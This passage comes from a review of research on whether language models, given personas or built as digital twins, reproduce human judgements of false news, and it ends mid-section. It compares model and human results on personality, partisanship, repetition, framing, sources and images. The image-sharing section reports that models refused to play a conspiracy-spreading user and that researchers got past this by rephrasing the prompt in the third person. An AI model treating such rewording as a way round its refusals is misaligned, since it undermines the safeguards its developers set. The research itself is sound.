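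Telling an exaggerated difference from an invented one requires a lot of human data. With 200 people in each group, chance can easily move a gap by about nine percentage points in either direction. The human party gap of 6 points could therefore be 15 points in the wider population, or there might be no gap at all. The simulated gap of 50 points is far too large either way, but these data can't show whether the model exaggerated a real difference or produced one that doesn't exist. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin would shrink to about three points, and a 6-point gap would clearly be real.

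### Personality: 336 people and their counterparts

Pratelli and Petrocchi used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o to simulate the 336 participants rating the same 24 headlines. The 12 true headlines came from the American broadcaster NPR and the 12 false ones from Snopes, and half of each set favoured liberals and half favoured conservatives. They presented the personality answers in two formats, one with standard agree–disagree labels (Likert) and one with more descriptive labels (Expanded). They ran each format at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7, giving four settings for each model.

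The table compares how traits relate to discernment in people and in GPT-4o. The correlations consider one trait at a time. The regression coefficients give the difference in discernment per point on a trait's five-point scale, holding the other four traits constant. The ranges cover GPT-4o's four settings.

| Trait | Correlation: people | Correlation: GPT-4o | Coefficient: people | Coefficient: GPT-4o |
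|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.06 | 0.35 to 0.45 | −0.13 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Agreeableness | 0.19 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.12 | 0.55 to 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Negative Emotionality | −0.02 | −0.59 to −0.52 | 0.02 | −0.10 to −0.07 |
| Open-Mindedness | 0.35 | 0.46 to 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.14 |

Pratelli and Petrocchi conclude that GPT-4o reproduced the human associations for Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Open-Mindedness, and diverged on the other two traits. This is true of the correlations' direction and statistical significance. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse. In the Likert format, its correlations for the same three traits were all between 0.01 and 0.07.

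Participants high in Negative Emotionality were no worse than others at telling true headlines from false ones, but GPT-4o's simulated people with that trait were much worse. With 336 participants, the true human correlation between the trait and this ability could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.09, while even the weakest of GPT-4o's correlations was −0.52.

Extraversion is harder to interpret because the two measures give different results. Extraverted participants had slightly worse discernment than introverts with otherwise similar personalities, while GPT-4o's characters showed almost no such difference. But GPT-4o's extraverted characters had clearly better discernment overall, because extraverts in this sample also tended to be more agreeable, conscientious, open-minded and emotionally stable, and GPT-4o linked all four traits to better discernment.

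In GPT-4o's simulation, every trait that people generally admire went with better discernment. In real people, these traits go with discernment less consistently. Pratelli and Petrocchi suggest that the models may have learned an idealised form of conscientiousness, and they cite research by Salecha and colleagues in which language models tended to give socially desirable answers on personality tests.

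### How similar are the two patterns?

Pratelli and Petrocchi also measured the match with cosine similarity, which compares the proportions in two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. A value of 1 means the proportions are identical. For the three traits with a significant correlation in people, most settings scored between 0.87 and 0.94, which seems impressive.

However, the test is very easy to pass. A simulation that gave all three traits the same positive correlation would score 0.92, higher than any of GPT-4o's four settings (0.87 to 0.90), despite containing no information about which trait matters most. All four settings also gave Conscientiousness a higher correlation than Open-Mindedness, whereas in people the correlation for Open-Mindedness was almost three times the one for Conscientiousness.

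Because cosine similarity ignores size, it also does not show how much stronger the simulated correlations were. The published correlations, including those between the traits, imply that the five traits together explain about 18% of the variation in discernment (R²) for people and between 53% and 63% for GPT-4o. Each GPT-4o figure comes from a single model, so averaging across models did not inflate it, although it did inflate the results of Choi and colleagues. Discernment is an average over 24 headlines, but this applies to both the people and their simulated counterparts.

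GPT-4o's R² was high because little besides personality varied among its simulated participants, not because every trait had a larger effect. An extra point of Open-Mindedness improved discernment by only 0.10 to 0.14 in the simulation, compared with 0.24 in people, yet its correlation with discernment was higher in the simulation. Together, the coefficients and correlations imply that the standard deviation of simulated discernment was only about half to two-thirds of the human one. Real participants with the same personality differ in their knowledge, politics and attention, which the prompt did not specify.

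### True and false headlines separately

Pratelli and Petrocchi also ran separate regressions for true and false headlines. These show that Open-Mindedness was associated with better discernment in both people and GPT-4o, but for different reasons.

| Effect of one more point of a trait | True headlines: people | True headlines: GPT-4o | False headlines: people | False headlines: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
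| Extraversion | 0.00 | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Agreeableness | −0.02 | −0.01 to 0.04 | −0.10 | −0.11 to −0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.03 | −0.01 to 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.09 to 0.00 |
| Negative Emotionality | 0.00 | 0.05 to 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.11 to 0.18 |
| Open-Mindedness | 0.08 | 0.10 to 0.13 | −0.16 | −0.02 to 0.00 |

Open-minded participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and two-thirds of their advantage came from giving false headlines lower ratings. Open-minded simulated characters were also better at this, but almost entirely because they gave true headlines higher ratings. They rated false headlines about the same as other characters did, so the simulation would mislead anyone who wanted to know which people believe false news.

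Of the five personality traits, GPT-4o matched people best on Agreeableness. In both, higher Agreeableness was associated with lower ratings for false headlines and made little difference to ratings for true ones, although the effect was weak in one of the four settings. For Conscientiousness, the result depended on how the personality answers were worded, which should not matter to a human reader. In the Likert format, conscientious characters gave false headlines lower ratings, as conscientious people did. In the Expanded format, they instead gave true headlines higher ratings.

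Anxious characters gave higher ratings to both true and false headlines, with a larger increase for the false ones. GPT-4o thus portrayed anxious people as generally credulous, a response bias that the real participants did not have.

### Weak points in the personality study

The headlines first appeared between January and April 2020, and both models learned from text written later. Their training data may have included the headlines, along with Snopes's verdicts on the false ones. If so, those verdicts could influence a simulated character's ratings, though the participants did not have them. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem in part of their study by using claims less than a week old.

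Another weakness affects the claim that a personality prompt changes the answers at all. Pratelli and Petrocchi compared the ratings with those from the same models given no personality. Each model gave only one such rating for each headline, so they added random noise to it and treated the result as a distribution. They then found significant differences in the shape of the distributions for all 24 headlines in every setting that used the participants' profiles, but the shape of the comparison distribution came from the added noise. The reported sizes of the differences also depend partly on the amount of noise, because they are measured in standard deviations. Sampling many answers from the model without a personality would have given a better baseline. This flaw does not affect the comparison between people and their simulated counterparts, which does not use the baseline.

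The agents also had no age, education or political views, although half the headlines favoured one political side and half the other. Pratelli and Petrocchi repeated the procedure with the profiles of 438 other people and report much the same patterns for discernment. GPT-4o therefore treats the traits fairly consistently, but we can't tell from this whether it treats them realistically, because those people took the personality test before the headlines existed and couldn't have rated them then. The results for false headlines alone were less stable. In the Expanded format, GPT-4o no longer showed a significant link between belief in false headlines and either Conscientiousness or Open-Mindedness.

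### Political identity

Political identity might affect judgements in a more complicated way than a personality trait does. In motivated reasoning, people process information so as to reach a conclusion they already favour, such as one that suits their political side. Haupt and colleagues describe the argument that people do this partly to stay connected to a group that shares their values. They also cite studies in which people who were better at deliberate thinking were more biased, because they were better at selecting information that fitted their existing beliefs. If this is right, a simulation has to make each side more lenient towards claims that suit it, rather than just make one party's supporters less accurate.

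Suppose Republican participants rate false claims that favour their party 2.6 out of 4 and false claims that favour Democrats 1.8, and Democratic participants do the reverse. Both groups average 2.2. A simulation in which every character rates every claim 2.2 would match each party's average but show no motivated reasoning. A simulation in which Republican characters rate everything 2.6 and Democratic characters rate everything 1.8 would not show any either, because its Republicans would be more credulous about all claims, a difference that doesn't exist among the real participants. To test for motivated reasoning, researchers need to compare how both groups respond to claims that favour each side.

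*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four earlier studies of political motivated reasoning on ten models from five families, without giving the models personas. The models did not appear to reason as the human participants had, so any partisan bias in a simulation would have to come from the persona prompt. The study does not show whether a model told to be a Republican or a Democrat would reproduce the human pattern. It also found that the information a model received could affect whether it offered an opinion at all. This could distort group differences in a simulation, because if a model declines to answer mainly when a claim is politically sensitive, the remaining answers no longer represent the whole group.

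### ChatGPT with a political identity

An older experiment is easy to misread as evidence that ChatGPT can imitate partisan bias. In July 2023, Haupt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 36 real tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, masks and hydroxychloroquine, a drug many people wrongly promoted as a treatment. Twelve tweets contained misinformation, such as the claim that masks "don't work anyway". The other 24 were opinions, corrections and neutral reports.

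The researchers told the model to suppose it was a person who was liberal or conservative, religious or atheist, rural or urban, and narcissistic or empathetic, with one of three levels of education. They ran each of the 48 possible combinations 30 times on every tweet, producing 51,840 answers. Each time, they asked the model whether the tweet contained misinformation and instructed it to align its reasoning with its assigned identity.

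| Identity in the prompt | Misinformation tweets correctly identified | Equivalent out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 8.2 |
| All five characteristics | 29.3% | 3.5 |
| Politics only | 19.2% | 2.3 |

Haupt and colleagues expected a conservative identity to lower ChatGPT's accuracy, since American conservatives were more likely to reject public health guidance on COVID-19. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt included a political identity, but it was almost the same for conservative and liberal characters. ChatGPT mentioned politics more often than any other characteristic when explaining its answers, and some of its explanations contradicted one another. The researchers therefore leave open whether it took on the characters' views at all.

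The study had no human comparison group, so even if the conservative characters had scored lower, that would not have shown that they resembled real conservatives. Suppose real conservatives would have identified 6 of the 12 tweets and real liberals 9. A simulation in which conservatives identify 1 and liberals 3 gets the direction of the difference right, but its scores are far too low for both groups. Lower accuracy also doesn't necessarily make a simulation more realistic, because a model can be inaccurate in many ways that no group of people is.

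Accuracy is also hard to interpret because it was measured only on the 12 tweets that contained misinformation. A model would score 100% if it called all 36 tweets misinformation and zero if it called none of them misinformation. A fall from 68% to 19% could therefore mean that the model became worse at telling the tweets apart, or only that it became more reluctant to call anything misinformation. The prompt may have encouraged this reluctance by defining misinformation as false information, "especially that which is deliberately intended to deceive", since a character might well think that a tweet's author was mistaken but sincere.

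Persona prompts of that period could lower performance even on tasks unrelated to identity. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) gave ChatGPT-3.5 reasoning problems and told it to answer as different kinds of people. Its average score was 33% lower as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied person. The drop came with incorrect assumptions about disability, which appeared in 96% of the sets of problems. A stereotype reduced the model's accuracy, and a low score from a "conservative" or "rural" persona could also reflect a stereotype rather than a real difference between people.

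### Group differences in opinion polls

The GPT-3.5 results are now mainly of historical interest, but newer studies of general opinion also find that models misrepresent groups. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a report from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, tested surveys answered by digital twins. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

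These two faults may have a common cause. A model that gives each simulated person the most likely answer for someone with that profile will turn a modest majority into near unanimity. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. If each simulated person gives the more common answer in their group, support becomes 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, and the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 100. This is stereotyping, because it treats what is typical of a group as true of every member.

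The same tendency can also erase a difference between groups. If 75% of one group and 55% of the other support a policy, a simulation that always gave the most common answer would have everyone in both groups support it. Belief in false news often fits this pattern, since most members of every group may reject a given claim, as most Republicans rejected the fabricated story about the migrant caravan. The simulation would then contain no Republican believers and so would show no difference between the parties. Real models are seldom this extreme, but the example shows why the same model might exaggerate group differences on one question and hide them on another.

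In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) found that language models compressed the differences between groups in some subject areas and exaggerated them in others. Ratto gave three leading models personas defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, then compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven areas including health, politics and technology. The models rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

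The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average, which ignores group differences. This can happen because a large enough exaggeration of a difference produces bigger errors than ignoring it. Suppose that 45% of one group and 55% of another agree with a statement. Giving both groups the average of 50% produces an error of 5 points for each. A simulation that gives 35% and 65% correctly shows which group agrees more, but its error is 10 points for each. If a simulation gets the overall average right, it is still less accurate than giving both groups that average whenever it more than doubles the true gap or reverses it.

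Morris, in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, found that simulated percentages for demographic groups were off by an average of 8 points. For the whole sample, the average error ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model. These figures give the size of the errors but not their direction, so they cannot show whether the models exaggerated or understated the differences between groups. The gap between men and women, for example, would be exactly right if a model were 8 points too high for both, but wrong by 16 points if it were 8 too high for one and 8 too low for the other. The results also need some caution because the report was written for Verasight, a survey company with an interest in showing that simulations cannot replace its participants.

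Pew, Ratto and Verasight all asked about general opinions and experiences, and errors in simulating views on employment or schools need not carry over to judgements of false headlines. But the personality study found exaggerated, invented and missing differences on headlines too. A uniform correction for exaggeration, such as halving every simulated gap, is unlikely to work, because Ratto found that the direction of the error changes with the topic and that different models sometimes misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. Some researchers have instead tried giving the model better information about each person, such as recorded beliefs in place of demographic labels.

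## Do models respond to repetition, framing, sources and images as people do?

People may judge a claim differently when they hear it again or see it next to a photograph. To test a warning label or a redesigned news feed on simulated people, researchers need a model that reacts to such cues about as strongly as people do. Most experiments on this question gave the model no persona, so they show the default reactions that a persona prompt has to build on. Few of these experiments also tested people on the same material.

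### Repetition

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, even without evidence for it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and first demonstrated it in 1977. In a typical experiment, participants rate how interesting some statements are, then rate the truth of a mix of those statements and new ones. More repetitions strengthen the effect, and a longer delay weakens it. The effect disappears if participants rate the statements' truth, rather than their interest, the first time. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth.

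In February 2023, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues had 1,000 British residents and 1,000 participants simulated with GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) rate statements from the same set of 100, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" (*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*). Each participant rated 32 statements on six-point scales for truth, interest, importance or sentiment, then rated another 32, half of which had appeared in the first set. GPT-3 retains nothing between requests, so the second prompt included the earlier statements and the model's ratings of them.

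The researchers described the effect of repetition with the formula

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

where r is a statement's average truth rating from participants who had not seen it before, r′ is the average from those who had, and 3.5 is the middle of the scale. The last two rows of the table apply the formula to a statement that newcomers find doubtful and one they find plausible.

| | People | GPT-3 |
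|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Tilt | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Boost for a statement that newcomers rate 2 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Boost for a statement that newcomers rate 5 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

Repetition raised truth ratings from both GPT-3 and people, especially for doubtful statements. GPT-3's offset was twice the human one, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.95. Repetition did not raise ratings of interest, importance or sentiment in either group, and it did not affect truth ratings when participants had already rated the same statement for truth.

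GPT-3 matched people only in the change in ratings, and the ratings themselves sometimes differed greatly. GPT-3 gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average of 6.0, the top of the scale, while people gave it 2.0. The boost from repetition also varied more between statements in GPT-3 than in people. When GPT-3 had seen a statement before, its ratings of sentiment and importance moved towards the middle of the scale, while people's ratings showed no clear shift of this kind. The published confidence intervals for GPT-3's shift exclude zero, although the paper does not mark it as significant.

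Newer models respond to repetition in different ways. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) used the same four kinds of rating in a simulated social media feed and collected 336,000 ratings of 100 statements. It distinguishes illusory truth from mere exposure, in which familiarity makes people like something more in general. Gemma-3-4b-it showed an illusory truth effect, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a mere exposure effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rated repeated statements slightly truer but lower on the other scales, which fits neither effect. GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth ratings and was mildly sceptical of repeated content. Changing the temperature made no difference.

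That study takes the human effect as established and tests which models reproduce it. All four models are small, so larger ones may behave differently. But a researcher simulating the spread of a rumour could get an illusory truth effect with one model and none with another, and GPT-3's result from 2023 can't be used to predict which models will show it.

### Framing

Framing means presenting the same facts with a different emphasis. In 2017, Bos and colleagues showed 7,286 people in 15 countries a mock news article predicting that people's money would soon buy less. One version was neutral, and the others blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Participants rated how much they agreed with the article's message and how willing they were to act on it, for instance by sharing the article. Blaming politicians slightly increased agreement, but blaming immigrants reduced both agreement and willingness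 to act. Bos and colleagues had expected every kind of blame to make the article more effective.

Griffin and colleagues gave the same four versions, in English, to participants simulated with GPT-3. Each prompt stated the participant's country, gender, age, education, level of political interest and ideology. They wanted to match the size of the human sample but reached their monthly usage limit after 2,153 simulated participants.

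| Effect in points on a seven-point scale | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming politicians, on agreement | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| Blaming immigrants, on agreement | −0.12 | −0.93 |
| Blaming politicians, on willingness to act | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.46 |
| Blaming immigrants, on willingness to act | −0.24 | −1.09 |

GPT-3 reproduced the result that had surprised Bos and colleagues, which is impressive, though their experiment may have been in its training data, since they published it in 2020. Where the human effect was significant, GPT-3's was four to eight times as large. The simulated answers also varied only about half as much as the human ones, so the exaggeration is even greater when measured in standard deviations. Blaming immigrants lowered agreement by about 0.09 standard deviations in people and 1.3 in GPT-3. A researcher could have used GPT-3 to learn that this framing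 backfires, but would have greatly overestimated the size of the effect.

GPT-3 also did not reproduce how reactions to the framing varied with relative deprivation, the feeling of getting less than one deserves, although the prompts included answers about it. Among real participants, blaming immigrants reduced willingness to act, but this effect was 0.09 points less negative for each extra point of deprivation, so it almost disappeared for someone three points more deprived than average. Blaming politicians also worked slightly better on more deprived people. Neither interaction appeared in GPT-3's answers. Its more deprived characters agreed with the article more and were more willing to act, as real people were, but they reacted to the framing in much the same way as contented characters.

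Griffin and colleagues checked 12 framing effects. Three were significant in the same direction in both people and GPT-3, four were significant in neither, two only in people and three only in GPT-3. They suggest that the missing interactions may be partly due to drawing each character's traits independently. If deprivation affects real people through a trait correlated with it, such as political affiliation, the characters lacked that correlation.

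### Wording that people ignore

Small changes in wording or in the order of options affect survey answers. People tend to agree with whatever statement a question contains, which survey researchers call acquiescence, and in written surveys they lean towards options near the top of a list. A model that did the same would be more realistic, but a model might also react to changes that people hardly notice.

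In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) rewrote questions from Pew's surveys of Americans in ways known to trigger five human biases. They also made versions with spelling mistakes that don't change people's answers, such as "Ovearll, do you tihnk sicence has made life eaiser". Nine models, seven from the Llama 2 family and two versions of GPT-3.5, answered each question 50 times. The study had no new human participants, so it compared the models with people only by the direction of the effects found in earlier research.

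None of the nine models showed all five human biases, and the spelling mistakes significantly changed every model's answers. The largest Llama 2 without chat training was the most human-like, but misspellings still changed its answers to the questions for three of the five biases. The chat versions of Llama 2, which had gone through alignment training, were less sensitive than the original versions to the wording that sways people and more sensitive to typos. Where a misspelling affected both versions, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat version.

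People are also easier to sway on questions they have no firm opinion about. In the models, by contrast, wording was less likely to have a significant effect where the original answers were more uncertain. How well a model reproduced the distribution of human opinion did not indicate whether it would react to wording as people do.

The study's test of acquiescence is weaker than the rest of it. The researchers reworded neutral questions to begin with "Wouldn't you agree", but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a negative opening of this kind itself influences people, so these questions can't isolate a tendency to agree. There are also only 176 of them.

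These models are old, but newer ones are also sensitive to the layout of a question. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) found that the order and labels of the options affected the answers of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 in similarity judgements, and that telling the models the order was random did not help. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of its simulated survey answers. After conversion to a common scale from 0 to 1, the average answers under the two orders differed by about 0.20, whereas order effects in human surveys are usually modest.

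On a four-point accuracy scale, a difference of 0.20 would be 0.6 points. If it affected true and false headlines equally, it would distort response bias but not discernment. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses each order half the time, which balances the average for a group. Each answer still contains the error, though, which is a problem when comparing a digital twin with one person.

### Sources

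Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people find a message more convincing when they consider its source credible. But it is hard to get people to use information about sources. Journalists at the company NewsGuard rate news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether they correct errors and disclose their owners. NewsGuard counts a site as reliable if it scores 60 or more. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* tested a browser extension that displays these ratings and found that it did not reduce people's misperceptions.

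In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) changed only the stated author of a text. Four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, including lockdowns, healthcare and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements, from 0 to 100%, under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. The prompt gave no information about the author in one condition, and in the other nine it attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, or to an AI model.

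When no author was named, average agreement was mostly above 90%. When the supposed author was "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at about 6 points. On international politics, its agreement fell by about 24 points, compared with 14 for Grok 2, 3 for o3-mini and a non-significant 5 for Mistral.

Germani and Spitale conclude that the models' ratings depended on whether an opinion matched the views expected of someone from the author's country. The details suggest this explanation rather than prejudice against Chinese people. Deepseek Reasoner rated one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", with the explanation that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal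 public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because the view didn't fit the American system. Naming a Chinese author made no visible difference on environmental topics.

If they are right, this is a different reaction from distrusting a source. A reader who distrusts Chinese authors would mark down all their statements, including those that agree with Beijing, while a reader checking whether a statement fits its author would mark down only the unexpected ones. Some people might find a Chinese supporter of Taiwanese independence unusually convincing, because the author is arguing against the official line. Germani and Spitale did not have people rate the statements, so we don't know how human readers would have reacted.

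Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) included people in their study, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*. They first had six models, among them GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, classify 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. The models rejected 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rated unreliable. They did worse on the sites it rated reliable, of which GPT-4o mini rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. All six were more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned right.

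The models classified sites almost as well from their web addresses alone as with the homepage text. Without the text, Gemini's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models had evidently learned many outlets' reputations in training. A simulated reader could therefore treat an obscure site as unreliable when the person it stands for has never heard of it.

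For the human comparison, 50 Italians with no training in fact-checking each judged six Italian news sites in a laboratory in Rome. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them by importance, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. The two groups had 27 sites in common.

The Gemini agents identified all the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable but were less accurate on the reliable ones. The human participants' ratings were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's. The agents rated as unreliable 77% of the sites that people rated as reliable. Both groups ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion, but the agents usually ranked ownership transparency in their top three, while people rarely chose it and often put it last. People cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

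These agents would be poor stand-ins for the 50 participants, although nobody had told them to answer as ordinary Italians, and a persona prompt might have changed the result. Loru and colleagues also suggest that people judge accuracy by understanding the content, whereas models rely on associations between words. The experiment offers little support for the claim about people, because it recorded which criteria they chose and what they decided but did not test how they decided. People who pay attention to style and cannot tell reliable sites from unreliable ones may not be reasoning very deeply either.

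In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media posts, but repeating the less credible source's claim was enough to reverse that preference. Schuster tested how models handle documents without asking them to simulate people, but a simulated social media feed presents the same conflict between repetition and source credibility. A study of digital twins examined how models weigh a post's source alongside its likes and political lean.

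### Images

A photograph can make a statement seem truer even when the photograph provides no evidence. Newman and colleagues (2020) found this effect, known as truthiness, with short factual statements. It may not extend to news, because Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis found that adding a picture to a headline made people more sceptical. Both findings concern belief, not sharing.

*Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (Plebe, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) measured resharing decisions by models that can process pictures as well as text. The researchers collected 500 political news items from PolitiFact, half true and half false, mostly from after mid-2024 so that the models were unlikely to know them already. Four models decided whether a social media user would reshare each item, both from the text alone and with the original picture. They did this for 25 versions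 of the user, including eight personality types and 16 combinations of sex, age, race and party, and answered ten times in each case.

The models often refused to act as an unpleasant person who spreads conspiracy theories. Plebe and colleagues avoided these refusals by writing the prompt in the third person, so that the models predicted what "a user on a social network" would do.

The models' sharing rate rose by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news when the items included a picture. These are relative increases, so a model that shared 30% of false items without pictures would share about 34% with them. For false news, the increase was 20.1% in GPT-4o-mini and 21.2% in Qwen2-VL.

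The first column of the table shows the picture's effect on all news, and the second shows how much larger that effect was for false news than for true news. The last three show how personality affected sharing. A positive number means the trait made the model share more.

| Model | Picture (r) | Extra effect on false news, percentage points | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
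| GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.52 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.18 | −0.7 (not significant) | 0.55 | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| LLaVa-1.6 | 0.14 | 2.3 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.40 | 6.1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | −0.37 |
| All four | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.42 | 0.33 | −0.26 |

Plebe and colleagues describe Claude-3-Haiku as the most robust model. It was the only one in which pictures did not favour false news in particular, but LLaVa-1.6 reacted less to pictures overall.

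Psychopathic and narcissistic characters shared more in every model, in line with research linking these traits in people to spreading misinformation. Party mattered much less, accounting for 2.4% of the variation in Claude-3-Haiku's decisions and 0.1% in GPT-4o-mini's. Democratic characters shared true news more readily than false news, while Republican ones shared both at similar rates. All these figures describe sharing in general and don't measure whether images influence narcissistic characters more than others.

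In the image study, neurotic characters shared less in three of the four models, whereas the anxious characters in Pratelli and Petrocchi's study were generally credulous. Both results could be right, since an anxious person might believe a story but hesitate to post it. However, the image study has no human ratings to compare with the models' results.

Plebe and colleagues compare their overall effect of 0.20 with human effects of roughly 0.25 to 0.29, which they estimated from earlier experiments. The comparison is weak, partly because the human experiments measured belief rather than sharing. This kind of effect size also depends on how consistently a picture shifts answers in one direction, and averaging the model's ten answers per item removes noise, which makes its reaction look more consistent.

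The researchers paired the text with a blank picture to check whether the mere presence of an image changes how a model processes text. Sharing did not change, so the content of the pictures mattered. But the prompt for items with pictures told the model to have the user identify elements in the image "that support the message". People scrolling through a feed receive no such instruction, and it could account for part of the effect. A better test of truthiness would show the models a photograph unrelated to the story, with a neutral instruction.

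### Sharing a bias or only the answer

A model shares a human bias if the same kind of process leads both to the same error, but it can also reach a similar answer through a different process. Although the difference hardly matters for predicting the results of an experiment already run on people, it matters a great deal for testing a new remedy, because a remedy that interrupts the human process may not affect the model's.

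*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people and language models always reach their answers by different routes, because models complete patterns of text and do not form beliefs. The argument is theoretical and doesn't predict where models' answers will differ from people's. Griffin and colleagues leave the question more open. They suggest that a model could have something like fluency, if its internal activity differs for statements it has already processed and this difference makes it more likely to output "true". It could also just reproduce a pattern from its training text, in which people often call frequently repeated claims true.

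In their own experiment, GPT-3 probably reached the same result as people by a different route. When people rate a statement for truth at first sight, this prevents the illusory truth effect, probably because it makes them think about accuracy early on. GPT-3 seemed to have the same protection, but its second prompt listed the truth rating it had just given, so it could have copied the number.

Removing the model's earlier ratings from the prompt would test whether it was copying them. If it then rated repeated statements as truer, even though it had judged their truth the first time, its apparent protection against repetition came from copying. People could do the same task after a delay long enough to forget their exact ratings.

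A second change would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the model's knowledge of how such experiments turn out. Researchers would write new statements and show them to people and models under four conditions.

| | Instructions say the statement appeared earlier | Instructions do not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| It did appear earlier | A | B |
| It did not | C | D |

If repetition itself makes a statement seem truer, ratings should be higher in B than in D, where the instructions give no hint. If the model is imitating a participant in a well-known experiment, the hint alone should make ratings higher in C than in D. Researchers need to test people in all four conditions too, because a false reminder might also influence them. With an open-weight model, researchers could then look for internal activity that marks a statement as familiar, suppress it, and see whether the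 increase in ratings disappears.

Researchers could test news outlets the same way, by showing people and models the homepage of a reliable site under the address of an unreliable one, and the reverse. The models in the study by Loru and colleagues did almost as well when given only the address, so their verdicts would probably follow the address. The Italian participants, who cared about tone and writing, would more likely judge the page itself.

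## What happened when people and their digital twins took the same misinformation experiments?

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,784 Americans with their own digital twins, whereas most of the experiments on cues compared a model with people in general or had no human participants. The researchers ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, and registered the outcomes and main analyses in advance. Two of the studies were about sharing misinformation. In one, accuracy nudges greatly improved the twins' discernment but did not clearly improve people's. In the other, the twins' decisions depended much more on likes and political slant than people's did.

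*Science Advances* published the study in September 2026. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* reprints the news release, which gives the same numbers of studies, people and outcomes as the latest preprint. The accuracy scores and correlations that InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026) quotes from the journal version also match the preprint's. The preprint's supplement describes both misinformation experiments in detail.

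### Building a twin from 500 answers

The twins came from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Database Report*. More than 2,000 Americans answered about 500 questions over four sessions totalling roughly two and a half hours. More than half of the questions came from personality tests. The rest covered demographics, cognitive abilities, economic preferences, well-known biases in judgement, and whether the person would buy certain products at certain prices. None of these categories covers news habits or trust in the media.

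The researchers created each twin by pasting one person's questions and answers, about 128,000 characters of text, into a prompt for GPT-4.1 (the April 2025 version). In the prompt, they told the model to answer a new survey as that person and to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". The real participants took the new surveys between April and June 2025. Each twin was in the same experimental condition as its human counterpart.

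People normally work through a survey in order, but the twin's prompt contained the whole survey, so later questions could influence GPT-4.1's answers to earlier ones.

### A nudge that worked only on the twins

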